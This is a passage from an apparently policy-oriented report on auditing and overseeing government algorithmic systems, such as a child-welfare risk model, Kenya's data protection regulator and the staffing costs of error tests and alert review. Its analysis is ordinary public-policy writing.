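One of the unpublished audits examined a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country that Eticas does not name. The model uses 280 details from seven government sources to decide which children local child-protection offices should look at first. An international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit, and Eticas got broad access to the data.

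The model predicted which children would enter a protection programme that separates them from their families, which happened to about 3 in every 1,000 children. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.94, meaning that it had a 94% chance of ranking a randomly chosen child who entered the programme above a randomly chosen child who did not.

Caseworkers get alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores. At that cut-off, the model missed 27% of the children who were separated from their families, so a caseworker who has heard the 94% figure and ignores a child without an alert would be trusting the model too much.

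The audit's figures also imply that only about one alert in 23 is right by the model's own standard. Among 100,000 children, of whom 300 are separated from their families, the model raises 5,000 alerts and identifies 219 of the 300. The other 4,781 alerts concern children who are not separated.

| Of 100,000 children | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated from their family | 219 | 81 | 300 |
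| Not separated | 4,781 | 94,919 | 99,700 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The 0.94 does not show how many children the model misses or how many of its alerts are false. Eticas says the rarity of the outcome inflates the figure, but this measure does not depend on how common the outcome is. The model is much better than chance, since 5,000 random alerts would catch only about 15 of the 300 children. Eticas did not compare it with caseworkers who had no model, so the audit can't show whether the country would be better off without it.

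The choice of outcome is a bigger problem than the 73%. The developers tried five targets and picked separation because it was the easiest to predict. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, sometimes because the agency never hears about them. The model learns to classify those children as safe. For the same reason, some of the 4,781 "wrong" alerts may have flagged children who did need help.

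The audit also found that the developers had left children aged 16 and 17 out of the training data, although the system scores them. They had removed indigenous status from the model, but indigenous children still got higher risk scores, and the removal had mainly made the difference harder to monitor. Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high score, probably in part because many migrant children have no national ID number and barely appear in the records.

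Eticas delivered the report in March 2020. Nobody released it, and Eticas does not know whether the government followed any of its recommendations. Six years later, Eticas published an anonymized account, as its confidentiality agreement allowed. Parents in that country still can't use the findings to question an alert, because they can't tell that the report is about the system that scored their child.

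The published audit examined Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit and released it in 2021. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the system's high-risk predictions for men were correct, compared with 39% for women. The system was also more likely to underestimate the risk to younger women. Hospitals in Brazil can read the audit and adjust. The sample came from a single hospital, so the percentages might differ elsewhere, but other researchers can check them.

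An evaluator therefore often has to choose between access to a system and the freedom to publish. Eticas saw records on 3.9 million children but could not publish its findings, while Amnesty could publish but had no access to the system it was studying. A contract can give an evaluator both if someone with leverage over the agency insists on it.

### Can funders require audits?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think funders can require checks when no regulator does. They argue that audits are scarce mainly because they lack funding, since skilled auditors appear wherever someone pays for the work. They want every funder of a public AI system to make independent evaluation a condition of the money, with stricter evaluation for systems that have more power over people. The project's own budget would cover the cost, and the contract would commit the project to publishing the findings before anyone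 knew what they were. Roughly a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated funding for AI in international development, an estimated 350 to 600 million dollars a year. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of none that has such a rule.

There are good precedents for creating a profession by making people submit to a check before they can get something valuable. In 2005 medical journals began requiring researchers to register clinical trials before they could publish the results, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. American securities law did something similar for financial auditors in the 1930s.

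The paper also cites an example that counts against its own argument. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to publish a yearly bias audit, but fewer than 5% of covered employers did. A requirement creates demand only if someone notices when people ignore it. A funder is well placed to notice because it can withhold the next payment.

Their claim about capacity is harder to accept as it stands. Elsewhere in the same paper they call state capacity "the binding constraint", giving the example of a landslide warning that is useless unless officials can get it to the village. The two claims are compatible if money limits the number of audits and capacity limits their effect. Kenya fits this explanation. Its government had a consultants' warning about the premium formula and an official audit of the contract but went ahead with both the formula and the contract, so more funding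 for evaluation would have produced only another report.

Eticas would profit from the rule it proposes. Its commercial arm sells the audits that funders would have to buy, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. The paper discloses both facts. These interests are a reason to doubt its claims that audits are cheap and that money is the main obstacle, since a firm that needs clients would naturally believe both. The paper gives no prices for Eticas's own audits. These interests don't undermine the count, which anyone can check against published audits.

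A deeper objection is that funders don't answer to the people the systems affect. Kenyans can't vote out a foreign foundation or a development bank as they can a government that signs a bad contract. A funder may also want to avoid bad news about a project it chose, as the World Bank may with digital ID. The child-welfare audit was unusual because the funder asked for it, and the public still never saw the report. In May 2026 the Gates Foundation and the AI company Anthropic announced a $200 million partnership for health and education in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that the resulting systems will depend on one company's model and on tests the company developed itself.

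Supporters of funder conditions can reply that without them there is often no audit, and that a requirement to publish gives citizens information their own government would have withheld. This is a strong argument for requiring publication, but a weaker one for conditions that dictate what a benefit system should do, because the country's voters should decide that.

Funders also can't influence every system. South Africa pays for its grant from taxes, and Kenya's consortium earns its money from members and hospitals. American aid paid for consultants who advised on Kenya's formula, so the donor had some leverage and could have insisted on a published error test before the work continued. But a government with its own money, or a supplier willing to wait for its fees, can avoid such conditions.

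### Combining the checks

| Who checks | Who can start it | What they can see | What they can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Anyone with a lawyer and the right to sue | What the parties file, and whatever the judge orders someone to examine | Changes to the rules or a shutdown, often after years of appeals |
| State auditor | The auditor | Contracts, accounts and records, if officials hand them over | A report to parliament |
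| Evaluator hired by the agency or funder | The client | Whatever the client supplies | Nothing, and the client may decide whether to publish |
| Evaluator working alone | Anyone | Public data and people's own accounts | Nothing, but can publish |
| Funder | The funder | Whatever the grant or loan agreement secures | Changes to the project while money is still owed |

The Buenos Aires face recognition case revealed so much because it combined several of these checks. The civil society groups that sued couldn't get the police data themselves, and the examiner who inspected the servers needed a judge to make the ruling. South Africa's plaintiffs had a judge but no examiner, so the public still doesn't know how many people SASSA wrongly refuses.

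A state with no regulator could make such combinations easier without creating a new body. Parliament could let the national auditor hire technical evaluators and require ministries to give them a sample of decisions, including refusals. The auditor would publish the results, which people could use in court. If a ministry did not reply within, say, three months, the finance ministry would withhold the next payment for its system. Kenya's auditor already has the mandate and the power to summon witnesses, so Kenya would mainly need to add the testing and the automatic penalty.

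A donor that pays for an evaluation could also let the national auditor choose the evaluator and receive the report at the same time as the donor. This would partly answer the objection about accountability, because the auditor reports to the country's own parliament. Involving funders would also help with timing, because they can withhold money before a system launches, whereas courts and auditors usually get involved afterwards.

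## What would the minimum take to run?

The seven safeguards proposed earlier need people to test software, review its decisions, hear appeals and, if necessary, switch it off. Almost any state can afford the testing. Reviewing decisions costs far more, and that cost depends on how many people the software flags.

### What regulators have to work with

Immaculate Kassait, the first commissioner of Kenya's data protection authority, asked for 50 million shillings and received 11 million, according to The Standard's *Data commissioner laments Sh11m budget*. The Standard reported that within its first year the office had 10 employees for 92 approved posts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *African DPAs Strategies Report* (2022) cites the office's forecast that it would lack 76% of the resources it needed.

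The office has grown a great deal since then. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* puts its budget for the year to June 2025 at 860.3 million shillings (about 6.6 million dollars). The report describes two employees as about 2% of the workforce, which suggests a staff of around 100. That year the office received 2,071 complaints, reviewed 76 impact assessments and completed 46 audits, 31 of them of public bodies. It complained that the Treasury paid it late and that companies wanted to hire its experts.

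Njaaga (2025), in *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*, reports that the office expects to fall 3.7 billion shillings short of the 12.6 billion it needs over five years. That looks optimistic. At its current budget, the office would receive only 4.3 billion over that period, so the gap could be more than twice as large.

Other regulators are weaker, or exist only in a policy document. Bangladesh's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) draw on their experience as civil servants there, and expect the country's planned data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the IT ministry, most with no background in machine learning. Rwanda's AI policy would cost an estimated 76.5 million dollars over five years, and the government had raised 1.2 million by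 2023, the year it approved the policy. That figure may be out of date, but the country's Responsible AI Office still hadn't opened in April 2026.

Even a regulator with staff may find it hard to act against its own government. Juma and Faturoti (2025), in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, note that ministers can issue directives to the regulators in both countries. Nigeria also funds its regulator through other regulators, which could give them influence over it. Uganda put its data protection office under the government's IT authority, according to UNCDF, a United Nations development fund. South Africa's regulator did fine the justice department $279,000 in 2023, but Juma and Faturoti record no other fine from it that year.

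### From law to working regulator

Kenya's government drafted a data protection bill in 2009, and parliament passed the law ten years later. The commissioner took office a year after that, and the commissioner's office took over four more years to reach about 100 staff. Uganda set up its office two years after passing its law, and Togo took more than five years.

These delays used to be more common in Africa. A 2021 report by the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative named ten African countries that had not yet established a regulator, according to Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative Releases African DPA Report*. By 2025, 39 of the continent's 55 countries had data protection laws and 34 had authorities, according to a company's survey reported in Business Today's *African Countries Playing Catch-Up in Data Privacy Protection*. The total of 34 does not account for how many staff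 each authority has.

Rich countries are late too. European Union members had until 2 August 2025 to name the national bodies that enforce the AI Act. A month or so after the deadline, only seven of the 27 had set up a single point of contact, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Ready Set Regulate Ireland's New National AI Office and Competent Authorities* (2025). In April 2026, Chowdhury and Das reported that eight had formally designated enforcement bodies. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both of the authorities the Act requires and another 12 had bills pending, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act.

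Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland met the deadline by giving the work to some 15 existing authorities. Those bodies already had staff, offices and legal powers. A small state could do the same with its national auditor, ombudsman and procurement office, and would probably achieve more that way than by founding seven new bodies.

### Illustration: testing before launch

Suppose a ministry wants to know how many of the people its new software rejects should have been accepted. It runs the software on old records without acting on the results, picks some of the rejected files at random, and has an officer recheck them. The number of files it needs is

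*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the wrongful rejection rate the ministry expects and *m* is the margin of error it will accept. The 1.96 means that the result should fall within that margin 95% of the time. If the ministry expects 10% and wants to be within 2 percentage points, it needs 865 files. At half an hour each, they take one person about 11 weeks.

Kenya's data protection authority pays its employees an average of roughly 2 million shillings a year. At that rate, the test would cost about half a million shillings, or less than 4,000 dollars. Kenya's 104-billion-shilling health contract is worth about 200,000 times as much.

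A ministry in a hurry could accept a margin of 4 points, which takes 217 files and less than three weeks. That would be enough to catch very bad software. If the pass mark were 5% and the rate in the sample were 10%, the true rate would probably lie between 6% and 14%, so the software would fail.

The half hour per recheck is the weakest assumption, because it is enough only if the file contains the correct information. Bismillah Bee's record in Telangana wrongly listed her family as owning a car, so an officer who reread it would have rejected her again. If each recheck needs a three-hour home visit, the 865 cases would occupy five people for 13 weeks. That would still cost only about 3 million shillings.

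To compare five regions with the same precision, the ministry would need 865 files from each. Measuring exclusion error is harder, because it also covers people who never applied. If one household in four qualifies for the benefit, officials would have to visit about 3,460 households to find 865 that do. A recent household survey can save most of that work, as it did for the journalists who rebuilt Kenya's premium formula.

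The required sample hardly depends on the size of the country. A programme that rejects two million people needs a sample of 865 files, and one that rejects 2,000 needs about 600. The test is therefore a greater burden for small states, which makes it a good task for them to share.

### Illustration: a limit on alerts

Suppose the software checks 1 million claimants for fraud, and 1% of them are cheating. It catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

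| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Innocent | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 85% of the flagged people are innocent, even though the software seems accurate. An officer who spends an hour on each case can review 1,760 a year, so the ministry needs about 34 officers. If the ministry reran the check every month, as South Africa does with its grant, and reviewed every alert again each time, it would need about 400.

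A ministry with five officers can review only 8,800 cases a year, and the backlog from one year's alerts would take them more than six years to clear. This suggests that the software should not raise more alerts in a year than officers can properly review. If it does, the ministry has to either make it more selective and accept that it will miss more fraud, or review a random share of the alerts and let the rest lapse. Everyone keeps their payments in the meantime.

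The five officers would find about 1,350 cases of fraud among 8,800 randomly chosen alerts, compared with about 88 if they checked claimants at random without any software. So a poor state that checks only a random share of alerts can still gain from the software without punishing anyone because of an alert alone.

A ministry could easily evade the rule by giving its officers five minutes per case and claiming that three people are enough. An outsider could catch this by checking how often officers clear the people they review. With these numbers, careful officers should clear about 85%. If they clear 10%, they are probably approving the software's output without checking it.

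The rule effectively blocks some systems. In September 2025, Kenya's police oversight authority had 287 of its 1,377 approved staff to oversee about 130,000 police officers, according to *How IPOA's inadequate staffing fuels police brutality* (Gumbihi, 2025). An office with one employee for about every 450 officers probably could not also check the alerts from a face recognition network.

### The bill for one system

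These tasks can be added up for the benefit system with a million claimants. The figures use Kenyan pay and assume that 10% of flagged people appeal and each appeal takes two hours.

| Task | Staff | Cost per year (million shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| Error test | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Review of 58,500 alerts | 34 | 68 |
| 5,850 appeals | 7 | 14 |
| Lawyers for the legal basis and the contract | 2 | 4 |
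| Total | about 43 | about 87 |

Pay would total about 670,000 dollars a year, or 67 cents per claimant. If the benefit pays 10 dollars a month, that is 0.6% of the ministry's spending on it. Kenya's data protection authority spends about four times as much in total as it does on pay, because it also funds offices, computers and public events. With the same overheads, the total cost would be about 2.4% of spending on the benefit.

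A state that can afford the benefit can probably afford the review, but a finance minister may still object. Stopping payments to the 9,000 cheats would save about 1.1 million dollars in a year, which covers the pay of 43 staff but not the full overheads. A ministry that skipped the review and cut off everyone the software flagged would appear to save 7 million dollars, which makes the review look expensive, but almost 6 million of that would be money owed to innocent people.

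Hiring could be slower than finding the money. Kenya's data protection authority has added about 22 people a year, and at that pace hiring 34 reviewers would take a year and a half. A benefits ministry has the easier option of retraining the caseworkers whose work the software was supposed to replace. Specialists are harder to find. Uganda's regulator says only 10% of people who handle personal data have specialised training, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Warns of Severe Data Protection Skills Shortage As Digital Transformation Accelerates* (2025).

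### What states can share or buy

| Task | Can a state share it or buy it in? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the error test and analysing the results | Yes | The same method works in every country |
| Inspecting a supplier's software | Yes | Several governments may use the same product |
| Writing contract terms | Yes | Governments that insist on the same terms have more leverage |
| Rechecking files and visiting homes | Partly | Outsiders can train the staff, but the staff have to speak the language and know the records |
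| Hearing appeals | No | The person deciding needs the authority to change the record and must be within reach |
| Stopping the system | No | Only the country's own law can give someone that power |

Sharing contract terms could matter most for small states. Kassait told reporters that Kenya's talks with foreign technology companies are "always lopsided" because the country depends on their infrastructure, according to allAfrica's *Kassait* (2026). Companies would find it harder to ignore ten countries that all refused to sign without a right of inspection than one country that did.

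Regional cooperation so far has mostly aimed to align laws. In April 2026 the Southern African Development Community, a bloc of 16 countries, met to validate a strategy for harmonising its members' data protection and cybersecurity rules, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* (2026). Benin's and Senegal's regulators met that spring to share practices. The digital trade protocol of Africa's free trade area gives countries five years after ratifying it to align their laws, according to TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor*. Similar laws would make a shared team of testers easier to run, because the team could apply one standard everywhere, but somebody would still have to hire the team.

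Nigeria has gone furthest in outsourcing oversight. Its regulator has licensed 307 private firms to help organisations comply with the data protection law, and organisations have filed more than 8,155 audit returns, according to Ekpeke (2026) in *Data protection ecosystem worth ₦16.2b, generated ₦5.2b in compliance revenue*. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (2026) announced that it has presented the model to its Kenyan counterpart. The firms do far more of this work than one office could, though the number of returns is still small compared with the 38,677 organisations on the regulator's register. The regulator has also completed 246 investigations, of which 11 led to major enforcement actions. These figures don't show how many of the audits were done well.

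An auditor paid by the organisation it audits has a reason to be lenient. Kenya also accredits private auditors, and it missed its target for company audits partly because some companies could not afford them. For government systems, the national auditor could choose the audit firm and pay it from a common fund. It could also choose the firm for donor-funded evaluations.

Chowdhury and Das suggest that poor countries concentrate on one well-funded regulator, training for civil servants, and two or three sectors, which fits the numbers here. The obvious sectors would be welfare, identity and policing. They also want governments to make their databases work together first, but linking them is riskier while nobody can correct the records, as Samagra Vedika showed.

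### Is money the real obstacle?

One could object that these sums matter little, even if they are right, because governments find money for what they want. Kenya's government put 13.6 billion shillings into Konza, a planned smart city, in 2024, about sixteen times the data protection authority's budget for the following year. It also spent at least 10 billion shillings on Huduma Namba. Most of the EU members that missed their deadline are rich, so a lack of money can't be the main reason.

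Chowdhury and Das disagree and call the gap structural. They cite the AGILE Index, a comparison of 40 countries, in which high-income countries are more than 40 percentage points ahead of middle-income ones in their ability to implement AI rules. The index is good evidence that capacity differs with income, but it doesn't distinguish poor governments that lack the means from those that have other priorities. Donors have also funded this area. According to the World Bank's *Data protection in development*, the Bank lent $274.4 million for digital rules and institutions between 2020 and 2024, more than eight times as much as in the previous five years.

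The objection seems mostly right for the short list of safeguards. A state that can buy a national system can pay for a test that costs a few thousand dollars. Kenya had such a test and launched anyway. But specialist staff are scarce, and a willing government without them would still struggle for several years.

Parliament could make oversight depend less on a government's willingness by committing in advance to set aside 1% of every government AI contract to pay for it. On Kenya's health contract, that would have been about a billion shillings, more than the data protection authority's annual budget. The money would have to go through parliament or the national auditor, because a regulator funded directly by the contracts it checks would have a reason to want more of them.

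A levy doesn't ensure that a regulator will use its powers or that a president will appoint a good one. Kassait remembers institutions answering her office's first letters with "Who are you?", but she also opposed the lawsuit over Huduma Namba's missing impact assessment. Her single six-year term ended in November 2026, and by 2 December parliament had approved her successor, Lydia Sitienei, according to Capital FM's *Parliament Approves Lydia Sitieinei's Appointment As Data Commissioner* (2026). Maisha Namba is already running, and Sitienei will have about ten times as many staff as Kassait had in her first year.
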